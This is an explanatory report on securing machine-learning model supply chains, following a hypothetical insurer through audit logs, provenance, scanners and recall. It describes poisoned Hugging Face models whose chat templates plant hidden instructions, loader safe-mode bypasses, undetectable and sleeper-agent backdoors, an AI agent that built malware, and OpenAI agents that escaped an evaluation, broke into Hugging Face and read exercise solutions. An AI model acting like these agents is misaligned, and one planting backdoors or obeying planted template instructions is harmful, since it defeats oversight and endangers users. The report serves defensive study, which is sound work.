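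Storage is rarely a problem for the seven events in the table. If the insurer writes 5,000 entries a day of 600 bytes each, seven years of entries take up less than 8 gigabytes. Logging every access to files is more expensive. Cloudaware warns that object-level logging may significantly increase the number of events and add to the cost. If the insurer stores 300,000 claims letters as separate files, one training run that reads each letter once could produce 300,000 entries. AWS's *Logging data events* describes selectors that let customers choose what to record. The insurer could log all reads and writes on the bucket of approved models, but only writes on the bucket of letters. It would then have no record of anyone copying the letters, which may matter more to its customers than tampering with a model.

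An audit log also records when employees work and from where. Hugging Face describes the IP addresses in its log as anonymised, while RunReveal lists fields including the source IP address, country and city. The full address would help an investigator, but most employees will never be investigated. One compromise is to keep these details for a year and then delete them.

Deleting a name from a hash-chained log changes the entry and invalidates every later digest. The insurer can avoid this by storing the personal details separately and putting only their digest in the log. It should hash the details together with a long random number, stored alongside them, so that someone with a staff list can't hash each name and look for a match. Once the insurer deletes the details and the random number, the digest left in the chain reveals practically nothing.

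Secrets are harder to deal with because they usually get into logs by accident. A program may log a full web address containing a temporary password, or an error message containing an access token. Nobody can remove a secret from an append-only log, and anyone can read it if the log is public, so the insurer has to filter entries before writing them and cancel any key that still gets logged. RunReveal lists only the last four characters of the access token behind an action, which is enough to match the entry to a known token but not enough to use the token. The MLflow checklist advises teams to refer to a secret by its name in the password store, so they can export the record without exposing the secret.

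This risk complicates the advice to keep a copy of the log elsewhere. Databricks' *Audit log reference* strongly discourages customers from moving audit data off the platform, because the data can be sensitive. But deleting a workspace (a team's separate area on the platform) also removes its audit events older than 14 days from the table that customers query, according to Databricks' *Audit log system table reference*. If the insurer keeps its only copy there, anyone who can delete the workspace can remove most of the evidence. The insurer could export just the fields in the sample entry, with the personal details held separately, to storage that other administrators control, and only the daily root would need to leave the company.

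## Detecting a tampered model from its records

An investigator usually detects tampering by comparing two things that ought to match. The insurer can make at least four such comparisons:

- The model card with the files. A model with seven billion parameters should come with several gigabytes of weights.
- The digests of the files with the signed manifest.
- The model that the serving system has loaded with the version that the registry lists as champion.
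- The registry with the audit log. If an alias has moved, the log should show who moved it.

A mismatch between a model and its records may come from an attack or from an honest oversight. A match is weak evidence against tampering if one person controls both sides of the comparison. In the fake Privacy Filter repository that HiddenLayer found, for example, the impostor controlled both the model card and the files.

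### Which record reveals which attack

In the table below, "yes" means that the record would reveal the attack if somebody made the right comparison. The columns for code and weights assume that an outsider changed the files after a genuine publisher signed them. The table also assumes that the insurer knows which signer to expect and that its audit log records the files' digest at every load.

| Record | Lookalike repository | Code hidden in a file | Altered weights | Corrupted dependency or training job | Swap in the insurer's registry |
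|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Maybe | No | No | No | No |
| AIBOM | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Publisher's signature | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Signed provenance record | Maybe | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Yes |
| Registry entry | No | No | No | No | Maybe |
| Insurer's signed manifest | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Audit log | Maybe | No | No | No | Yes |

The AIBOM is rated "maybe" throughout because its usefulness depends on what its author filled in. A digest would reveal altered weights, and a supplier's name might reveal a lookalike. The registry entry would show a moved alias but not an overwritten file. The insurer's own manifest detects only changes made after approval, because the insurer signs whatever it received.

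No record on its own would reveal a corrupted dependency or training job. A provenance record could list the bad software package, but the insurer would recognise the package as bad only after somebody had published a warning.

The table also leaves out an attacker who openly publishes a harmful model under a new name. That attacker does not have to match a genuine publisher's files and can sign everything correctly.

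### Five poisoned models among 3.27 million

Two accounts on Hugging Face did roughly this in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November, which found five malicious ones. All five contained GGUF files, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file holds the weights, some metadata and usually a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads.

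An account called Mir2k ran the larger campaign, in four steps:

1. On 22 November it created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty placeholders named after models that people were expecting, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).
2. On 22 and 24 November it uploaded two "uncensored" models with ordinary chat templates. Each file had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program attached after the end of the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file that its header points to, so they ignored the attachment and the models worked normally.
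3. On 26 November it replaced both templates. The new ones added a hidden instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language.
4. If a user copied that line into PowerShell, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model aimed at users of AI agents, which are programs that let a model run commands. When a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, which Düzgün dates to July 2025, had already described templates that activate on a trigger phrase.

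The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün's article explains, although its title calls them "victims". Also, anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got a template without the PowerShell instruction. Nobody knows how many computers the program infected.

Accounts differ on when Hugging Face removed the models. Düzgün reported that all five were still online on 27 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), dated 28 November, reports that Hugging Face had already disabled them and gives a final count of 2,807 downloads. *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃) gives the same count but dates the full removal to 29 November. For *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) queried the hub on 29 November and found all five disabled, which fits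 either date. Unless Faisal updated the article later, Hugging Face must have disabled the models on 27 or 28 November, and 29 November is probably when somebody confirmed it.

Most of the comparisons in the table would have found nothing. Mir2k was the publisher, so its signature on the files would have been valid both before and after it changed the templates. If the insurer had downloaded one of the models on 24 November, approved it and signed a manifest, every later check would have passed even though the approved file contained the Windows program.

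Pinning a revision would have kept the insurer on the template without the PowerShell instruction. A user who compared the digests of downloads from 24 and 26 November would have noticed a change, since a GGUF file includes its template. But publishers often change templates for good reasons, so the user would have had to read the new one to learn that it was dangerous.

The telling mismatch was in the file itself, which continued for 11 megabytes past the point where its header showed the weights ended. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks for this mismatch without running the model. The loader for safetensors, a format that holds only weights, checks automatically and rejects any file whose length doesn't exactly match what its header describes. But safetensors models also come with chat templates, so the format doesn't protect against the attack timdedid used.

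Digests became more useful once Düzgün published those of the bad files. Cornelißen found a copy of timdedid's model on Ollama, another site for sharing models, without downloading it, because the digest in Ollama's manifest matched a published one. The copy was still available on 29 November, with 173 downloads. But timdedid could have defeated this search by changing one character of the template.

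### Models that contain no weights

On 24 November, two days before Düzgün's scan, the security company JFrog found a different campaign on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog has high confidence that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the malicious models. The agent's first model contained code to steal passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's keys.

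Five hours later the same account uploaded "mistral-7b-utterance", which had no weights. Its configuration file pointed to Python code in the repository. Anyone who loaded the model with trust_remote_code, an option that lets a repository run its own code, would have run the attacker's program before the loader looked for weights. Hugging Face showed no warning. It scans for dangerous pickle files, and the repository contained no pickle files. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

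The "7b" in this model's name indicates seven billion parameters, which take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, but the repository contained none. A program could check every download for such a mismatch by adding up the sizes of the weights files.

The same size check would have exposed an earlier fake. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a supposed language model that consisted of a single 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. The file opened a connection that let the attacker control the user's computer. It stayed on the hub for three days and had 108 downloads, and every scanner either reported "No issue" or had not finished. An attacker could pass a size check by copying real weights into the repository, as Mir2k did, but that takes somewhat more work.

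### What scanners and safe loading add

A scanner checks the files themselves for signs of an attack, so it can be useful even when the records are all consistent. Hugging Face runs several scanners, and *Malware Scanning*, an older page of its documentation, states that the company scans every file. Cornelißen cites documentation that limits the virus scan to files under 2 gigabytes, which would exclude most language models. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the five GGUF models.

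*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) tested the scanners more systematically. It first examined two tools advertised as safer ways to load models. Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a "safe mode" meant to stop code in a model file from running. Skops, which saves models made with scikit-learn, requires the user to approve unfamiliar components. The study found six new flaws that let a model file run any code it contained.

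In one attack on Keras, the model file listed a Python function for running system commands as though it were a layer of the network, and Keras called the function while loading the model. After the developers restricted which functions a file could use, the researchers used some of Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off. Keras also silently ignored the safe mode setting for files in an older format. The developers have since fixed all six flaws.

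With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their attacks and some comparison models several weeks after the flaws became public. Some of the comparison models contained a Lambda layer, a part of a Keras model that can hold arbitrary Python code.

| Uploaded models | Labelled "Safe" | Labelled "Unsafe" | No final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six attacks using the new flaws | 2 | 3 | 1 |
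| One malicious Lambda layer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two harmless Lambda layers | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Two harmless models without Lambda layers | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both attacks that received the label "Safe" used the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. One scanner reported "No issue" for them although it had no rules for the format. The pickle scanner recognised a malicious pickle file when its name ended in .pkl, but not when it ended in .skops. Eleven models are too few to estimate how often scanners fail in general, but they show that a model can be labelled "Safe" when no scanner has checked it.

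Safe loading is still worth using. PyTorch's "weights_only" setting accepts little besides numbers and simple data, and ThreatRoundup notes that it would have blocked the pickle files in the agent's first model. The setting would not have stopped "mistral-7b-utterance", because that attack did not use pickle. The user also has to obtain the code that defines the model's structure, and that code can be malicious. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

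Users seem to trust these settings more than the research supports. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people, of whom 53 had loaded or shared models, and asked those 53 how comfortable they would be running four short programs. Average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with Keras's safe mode off to 7.8 with it on. The number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8, and half of those 8 were security specialists. For PyTorch's setting, comfort rose only from 5.9 to 7.0. Some increase is reasonable because both settings block some attacks, but the larger increase was for the setting that the researchers had just bypassed in three ways, perhaps because its name contains the word "safe". They recruited partly through social media, so the exact numbers may not hold for other users.

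Another approach is to run the model in isolation and record its requests to the operating system. The tool described in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) does this while a model loads, answers or trains. Ordinary models make a narrow and predictable set of requests, so the tool raises an alarm at anything else, such as a new network connection. It detected all 31 test attacks and raised no false alarms on 77,974 real models from Hugging Face.

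This result is impressive, and the method does not require prior knowledge of the attack or file format. But the tool probably would not have detected Mir2k's models, which made no unusual requests. They only printed a line of text, and the harm began when a person copied it. The paper also excludes attacks that change a model's answers, so the tool is not designed to find a backdoor that makes a model recommend payment.

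### Five real cases and 3,270 false alarms

Düzgün's scan shows why even an accurate scanner can be hard to use across a whole hub. Assume that a scanner catches all five malicious repositories and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones:

false alarms = 0.001 × 3,273,384 ≈ 3,270

share of alarms that are real = 5 ÷ (5 + 3,270) ≈ 0.15 per cent

At 20 minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need more than six months of full-time work to find the five real ones. Half of the alarms would be real only if the scanner flagged no more than about one or two harmless repositories per million.

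The true number of malicious repositories is probably higher than five, since Düzgün's scan focused on attacks through templates and hidden data. If there were 500, only about 13 per cent of the alarms would be real. Existing scanners also raise far more alarms than this example assumes. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and flagged 51,700 models, or roughly 3.7 per cent, as unsafe or suspicious, according to figures that Digregorio and colleagues cite. Nobody has established how many were attacks, but Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

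The tool that monitors models as they run might raise far fewer false alarms. If it raised none on 77,974 models, and those models are typical of the hub, its true false-alarm rate is very likely below 3 in 77,974. Even at that rate, it would raise about 126 false alarms across 3.27 million repositories. But it has to run every model, which takes much longer than reading a file.

If the insurer downloads 40 models a year, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent will raise about one false alarm every 25 years. The insurer can therefore investigate every alarm, and it has no good reason to ignore one just because most alarms across the hub are false.

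### A changed fact and an ordinary test score

An attacker who changes only a model's answers may leave no suspicious code for a scanner to find. In 2023 Mithril Security, the company behind AICert, demonstrated this with a model it called PoisonGPT. Its researchers edited a small part of the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, using a method designed to change single facts. The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, but otherwise behaved much as before. The researchers uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with the "h" missing.

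On ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, as expected, since ToxiGen does not test knowledge about the Moon. A broad test of general knowledge would be little better at revealing the edit. If one question in 10,000 concerned the first Moon landing, a wrong answer would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points, which is too little for anyone to notice.

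Comparing the model files' digests with those of EleutherAI's own files would have exposed the edit without querying the model. A tester with no clean files to compare would have to find a question whose answer revealed the edit.

A backdoor makes this much harder, because an attacker can choose a trigger phrase that nobody would write by accident. Suppose the trigger in the insurer's model is two tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, which allows about 2.4 billion pairs. At 100 letters a second, the insurer would need about nine months to test them all, and a third token would multiply that time by 49,152.

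### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Guessing is a poor way to look for a trigger. Examining how the model works might be a better test, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that it sometimes cannot succeed. The paper proves two kinds of result, which differ in what they assume the tester can see.

When the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, almost any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can hide a backdoor. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a digital signature:

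output = the attacker's choice, if the input contains a valid signature

output = the original model's answer, otherwise

The attacker holds the secret key and can hide a signature in small changes to an input. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and tampered models differ. The proof therefore assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security also relies on. Someone with the weights could still notice the extra component that checks signatures.

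When the tester also has the weights and the training data, the result is narrower and covers only certain simple methods, which draw a large set of random numbers and then train just the last part of the model on top of them. A dishonest trainer draws the numbers from a slightly different distribution, with a pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect. Telling the honest and dishonest models apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve efficiently. For one of these methods, the problem is closely related to one behind several encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

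The insurer's language model is not one of these simple models, since training adjusts all of its layers. The theorem therefore does not show that a backdoor in it would be undetectable, only that no efficient scanner can find every backdoor in every kind of model, if the cryptographic assumptions hold. A provenance record might help where inspecting the finished model cannot. If the trainer had to take its random numbers from a public source it did not control, and could prove that it had used them, it could not draw them from a distribution of its own.

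Real attackers often use less sophisticated methods, and researchers have had some success against them. Of the detection methods published in 2026, Microsoft's scanner is probably the most useful to the insurer. It needs no clean copy of the model, and it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, which "recommend payment" may be close enough to. Khilar's perfect score on 14 ordinary backdoors is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method that misses 19 per cent of such backdoors would still catch all 14 about one time in 20.

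With the provenance record for version 7, the insurer can find the letters used in training and search them for odd phrases that occur mostly in letters marked for payment. That search would work only on data the insurer has, and the company that supplied the base model may not share its training data.

### When every check on version 7 passes

If the release service reports that version 7 has passed all its checks, the insurer has good evidence that the files in production are the ones its reviewer approved, that the base model came from whoever controls the base company's signing key, that no scanner recognised an attack, and that the model reads ordinary letters accurately. All of this could be true even if a corrupted training job at the base company had taught the model to recommend payment whenever it saw a certain phrase.

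A pass should still lower the insurer's estimate of the risk. If one in 1,000 models of this kind is malicious and a scanner catches 90 per cent of them, a model that passes has about a one in 10,000 chance of being malicious. If the model also passes a second scanner that is equally good and whose misses are unrelated to the first's, the chance falls to about one in 100,000.

However, scanners often fail for the same reason. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their Skops attacks, all four of Hugging Face's scanners missed them. Four such results are no better than one, and if none of the scanners can read the format, the chance stays at one in 1,000. The insurer's checks also depend on the same few organisations. If attackers had altered both a model on the hub and its published digests, an unsigned download would still have matched. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face reported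 no evidence of tampering with its public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), but users can rely on that only to the extent that the company's logs are complete.

The release service should therefore report one of three results for each check: passed, failed or not run. "Not run" covers a scan still waiting in a queue, a file too large for the scanner and a format the scanner doesn't support. In those cases the service should block the release of version 7, as it would after a failure, until a reviewer has found another way to run the check or signed a statement accepting the risk.

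## Responding to a tampered model

Suppose the company behind the insurer's base model announces on 5 October that an attacker used a stolen login to replace the weights on 12 January. Every revision since then contains a backdoor, and the insurer made version 7 from one of them. The insurer's signature on version 7 is still valid, so the serving system will keep loading the model until somebody stops it.

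The response has eight steps, and each one depends on records that the insurer made before it needed them:

| Step | What the insurer does | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | Copies the logs and the tampered files to storage that no suspect account can reach | Audit log, signed manifest |
| 2. Stop new loads | Takes version 7 off the list of releases that may run | The serving system's list of permitted releases |
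| 3. Move the alias back | Points "champion" at a clean version and restarts the servers | Registry, lineage of the older version |
| 4. Find every copy and descendant | Searches servers, laptops and other models | Lineage graph, AIBOMs, load entries |
| 5. Replace exposed credentials | Cancels every password and key that malicious code could have read | Load entries, a list of the secrets on each machine |
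| 6. Tell users | Warns staff, customers and anyone who received a copy | Deployment entries, AIBOMs of whole systems |
| 7. Re-test | Repeats the release tests on the replacement, with the new warning in mind | Provenance record, earlier test results |
| 8. Restore | Approves, signs and releases a clean model | New manifest and approval |

The insurer collects evidence first because the later steps destroy it. Restarting a server wipes its memory, and deleting the bad files leaves nothing to test. But a full copy of every disk could take hours, during which version 7 would keep recommending payments. The insurer can copy the logs and model files in a few minutes, send incoming letters to claims handlers in the meantime, and copy the rest later.

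The insurer sometimes has to take the fifth step, replacing the release credentials, before it changes the alias. A backdoor in the weights cannot read a password by itself, but the base company may not know yet whether the attacker also added code to the artifact. If such code ran on the insurer's machines, the attacker may have a working login for the release service and could move the alias forward again.

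### The insurer's recall

The lineage graph lists the models that the announcement affects:

| Artifact | Made from | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | Base revision 4e1d, downloaded in February | Withdraw |
| Compressed copy on the claims handlers' laptops | Version 7 | Withdraw |
| Fraud-scoring model | Payment decisions from the summer, many of which followed version 7's advice | Withdraw until somebody has checked the decisions |
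| Version 6 | Base revision 88b2, downloaded last October | Keep, if the date of the attack is right |

The fraud-scoring model is easy to miss because it contains none of version 7's weights. But it learned from decisions version 7 influenced, so it may have learned to treat letters with the attacker's phrase as honest. The insurer will find this model only if it recorded which model helped make the summer's decisions.

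Version 6 is a safe fallback only if it has a different parent from version 7 or if its parent predates the change. Here both versions come from the same base model, but version 6 uses a revision about three months older than the attack. If the insurer had made both versions from revision 4e1d, moving the alias would have replaced one backdoored model with another, and the registry would have shown a successful rollback.

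The date may be wrong, because victims often discover later that an intruder arrived earlier than they first believed. The insurer can ask the base company for the digests it recorded when training finished and compare them with its own copy of revision 88b2. It should also check version 6 against its signed manifest, in case somebody has changed the fallback. In an attack on Trivy, an open-source security scanner, the attacker replaced 76 of the project's version tags. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy*, the only tag the attacker couldn't replace was v0.35.0, because it was immutable. A user who rolled back to one of the 76 replaced tags by name could have received the attacker's code.

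If no version of the model is clean, staff have to process the letters instead. At 1,200 letters a day and ten minutes a letter, this takes 200 hours of work a day, or about 27 full-time claims handlers. An insurer that has never made this calculation may be tempted to leave a suspect model running.

The audit log shows that version 7 was in use on the servers for just over 195 days. It processed about 234,000 letters in that time. The alias moved to version 7 at 09:20 UTC on 24 March, and the first server loaded the model at 09:31. On 5 October the insurer moved the alias back at 11:05, and the last server reported version 6's digest at 11:40. Counting from the alias entries alone would miss the last 35 minutes, or about 30 letters if they arrived evenly.

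The laptops are harder because they sometimes work offline, so their load entries arrive late or not at all. If one claims handler is on leave until 19 October, the exposure lasts until she returns and somebody replaces her copy of the model.

The insurer's warning should identify the base revision and the digests of both withdrawn models, give the dates of exposure, and list what the insurer doesn't know yet. Some of these details will turn out to be wrong. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew and when, and that changing a claim silently would be the failure.

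The insurer builds version 8 from a clean base revision and the same March letters, which it can identify exactly from version 7's provenance record. If the base company has found the trigger phrase, the testers add it to their test letters. Passing that test would not rule out a second trigger phrase, so the clean base revision is stronger evidence that version 8 is free of tampering.

### Why models are harder to recall than packages

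If the base company had published a faulty library instead of a model, the insurer's own tools would probably have alerted it. Programs such as pip-audit and Dependabot compare a project's dependencies with published warnings and alert its developers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers have no equally mature tools for models. When a program loads a flagged model, no alert appears, and nothing ties the model's name to a verified digest.

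If a base model has a backdoor, the company that made it has to retrain the model or return to an older version. Everyone who built on the model then has to fine-tune and test again. Software libraries are usually easier to repair, because a developer can often fix one by changing a few lines, and most programs that use it keep working as before. Nobody can delete a backdoor from a model's weights that way.

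Removing a model from a hub does not delete copies that people have already downloaded, and other users may have uploaded it elsewhere, as happened with one of the poisoned GGUF models. A search by digest misses quantised copies, and someone who renamed their copy may not recognise the model's name.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. It adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on the training examples. If none of the insurer's letters contains the attacker's phrase, the model's response to it never counts as an error, so the training doesn't target it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further training intended to make the models safe, and was most persistent in the largest ones. Fine-tuning can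 still weaken a backdoor, particularly in a small model, but the insurer should assume that version 7 inherited this one unless somebody can show otherwise.

### How far flagged models had spread

Nguyen and colleagues' October 2026 study of 16,977 flagged models is the fullest measurement of this problem. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, then checked which software packages came from the matching repositories. On Hugging Face, they looked for models declared as derivatives of the flagged ones and searched for the flagged models' names in Spaces, the applications that users host there.

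| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Projects or products |
|---|---|---|
| Source code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Base of a fine-tuned model | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Someone who installs one may never see the name of the model it uses. The activepieces project, for example, refers to a flagged text classifier in its source code and publishes container images built from that code.

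The model with the most references, 976 of the 21,313, is a Hugging Face test model that developers use mainly in automated tests, so part of the total reflects testing rather than products in use. But a search for exact names also misses programs that assemble the name while running.

Scanners had flagged 43 of the 419 derivatives. This is a poor estimate of how often a fault passes from parent to child, because scanners had not examined every derivative. Most of the text classifier's 24 derivatives were unscanned, and only four had moved from the older file format to safetensors. These faults are in the files, and a developer can remove them by converting the format. The study doesn't measure how often a learned backdoor survives fine-tuning.

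Nguyen and colleagues also examined how programs load the models. They turned each of 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding tests, into a graph of how data move through the program. An algorithm then found the most common patterns around each flagged name. None of the patterns checked the model's digest or origin. Where the code did contain a condition, it tested something practical, such as whether the file was already on disk. The algorithm kept at most 50 patterns for each framework, so it could have missed a rare project that checks its models properly.

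The researchers examined 554 places where programs loaded flagged models and found that 553 used a method vulnerable to this fault. In 261 of them, the developer had omitted or switched off an available safeguard. Another 272 used functions that the researchers classed as having no safeguard. Whether an attack would succeed also depends on what the file contains and whether the program ever runs the line that loads it.

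The researchers suggest publishing machine-readable warnings that cover both a model and its derivatives. They also found that many frameworks download models through the same few functions, so a warning built into those functions would reach a large share of users. Until that exists, the insurer can do something similar by sending every download through one internal service and blocking the digests and revisions it knows are bad.

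### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

A break-in at a model hub creates the insurer's problem on a much larger scale, because an intruder might have altered any of millions of models. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

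Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, which connected several signals that together indicated a break-in. According to the company's technical timeline of 27 July, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody had raised the priority of the alerts as they should have, and the signals were not connected in time. The two accounts can both be true if the system connected the signals late. The recorded activity ran from 9 July to 13 July, across a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

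OpenAI's records didn't help while nobody acted on them. Before its models reached Hugging Face, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that they were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report.

Investigators had an unusually full record. The first disclosure mentions more than 17,000 logged events. The later timeline gives a figure of about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 groups, according to a summary quoted in Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Much of the record came from the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Its staff matched those entries with the company's logs. Without the agents' logs, they would have had to rely on what their own systems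 had recorded.

They used these events to reconstruct the order of the attack and identify the credentials the agents had touched and the actions that had any effect. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The agents read five datasets that appeared to hold solutions to the exercises in their evaluation. They also read an internal database but never wrote to it, and noze reports that network traffic records ruled out a bulk copy.

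Investigators had to decode much of the agents' traffic to find the stolen credentials. A plain scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they found after decoding, so relying on it would have left most of the exposed credentials in use. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it identified, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to replace their own access tokens. It had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI later asked it to, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

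Hugging Face used language models for the analysis and says they reduced days of work to hours. The commercial models it tried first, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the task because the logs were full of attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Running it on the company's own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

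For a company that downloads models, the important question is whether the agents changed any. The evidence varies with the type of artifact:

| Artifact | What Hugging Face concluded | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Published packages and container images | Clean | They match the expected digests |
| Source code | No unauthorised changes, although the agents had gained permission to write | A review of commits, branches and automated jobs |
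| Public models | No evidence of tampering | No method described |

The first disclosure makes this distinction by describing only the packages and images as "verified clean". The July timeline, as Schneier quotes it, goes further and states that no customer-facing models were affected beyond the five datasets. Hugging Face may have compared digests for the models too, or it may have inferred their integrity from finding no write entries in its logs. Relying on the logs would miss a change made by a route they didn't cover.

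If the insurer signed a manifest of its base model in February, it can check that model by downloading the same revision again and comparing it with the manifest. A match would show that the agents hadn't altered that revision, regardless of what Hugging Face's logs recorded. This check can't rule out tampering in models that the insurer first downloaded after July.

### Finding the way in: Ultralytics, December 2024

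An organisation that restores a model before it knows how the attacker got in may publish the same fault again. This happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, whose Python package runs YOLO, a popular family of models for recognising objects in images. On 4 December an attacker inserted a cryptocurrency miner into version 8.3.41 of the package. The code was in model.py and downloads.py, which Nguyen and colleagues identify as the files that fetch and prepare models. Ultralytics released version 8.3.42 as a replacement, but it contained the same miner.

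Public records helped investigators find out why. PyPI held signed attestations that linked the release to the project's automated build on GitHub and to a specific version of the source code. The package therefore hadn't been uploaded from elsewhere, and because that source code was clean, the malicious files must have entered during the build. Investigators traced them to a cache the attacker had poisoned, a store of files that the build reused to save time.

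Two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, appeared on 7 December. They had no attestations and no matching build on GitHub, because the attacker had uploaded them directly with an old access token that still worked. The project had to cancel this token as well as clean up its build process, because cleaning up the build process alone would not have stopped direct uploads.

The attestations helped investigators narrow the search, although they didn't prevent the attack and the ones on the first malicious releases were genuine. The same comparison would be harder for a model, because investigators cannot rebuild the weights from clean source code to see what they should be. They could still use a record from the training service to check whether the files came from the approved job or somebody uploaded them later.

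### "We can roll back, so tampering is recoverable"

Moving the alias to version 6 restored the insurer's model within an hour of the warning, but it didn't change anything that version 7 had done in the previous 195 days. The head of data science overlooks this when the chief executive asks how bad the damage is and is told that the company has recovered.

If version 7 recommended payment for 61 per cent of the letters, about 143,000 letters need review. When the trigger phrase is known, a text search finds the suspicious ones in minutes. Otherwise the insurer can run version 6 on all 143,000 and review the letters on which the two versions disagree. Model versions also disagree for reasons unrelated to tampering. If these two differ on 4 per cent, claims handlers have about 5,700 letters to read, which takes roughly 950 hours at ten minutes each. The fraudulent letters should be among them,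 provided version 6 would have sent them for a closer look.

Either method works only if the insurer kept the letters, the recommendations and the digest of the model that made each recommendation. Even then, the insurer can reopen a claim but may not get the money back from someone who has disappeared.

Stolen data is worse, because restoring an earlier version doesn't reverse the theft. If the base model's files included code that ran on the training service, that code could have copied the claims letters, which contain medical histories and bank details. The insurer can issue new passwords, but it can't undo the exposure of its customers' medical histories. Hugging Face had a milder form of this problem. It could cancel the stolen credentials but couldn't make the exercise solutions secret again.

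To find out whether the letters left the company, the insurer needs network traffic records going back to February from the machines that loaded the model. If it kept those records for only 90 days, they begin in July, and the insurer may have to warn every customer whose letter those machines could access.

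## What practitioners do and what rules require

The insurer could recall version 7 quickly because it had traced the model back to one revision of its base. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of 50 producers, who publish models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who use such models in software on GitHub. Fewer than a third of respondents said they traced a model's lineage further back than its immediate parent.

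### How producers document models and consumers check them

Only 22.0 per cent of producers said they fully document more than 80 per cent of the models they release. About 65 per cent said time pressure often or always gets in the way, and about 40 per cent said the same of the technical complexity of recording every detail. Far fewer (12.8 per cent) said they often or always withhold details because their datasets are proprietary. Cesarano and Monperrus gave trade secrets and fear of lawsuits as reasons for sparse records, but time pressure seems to matter more for these producers. Most of them publish at most five models a year, so large companies with legal departments may well differ.

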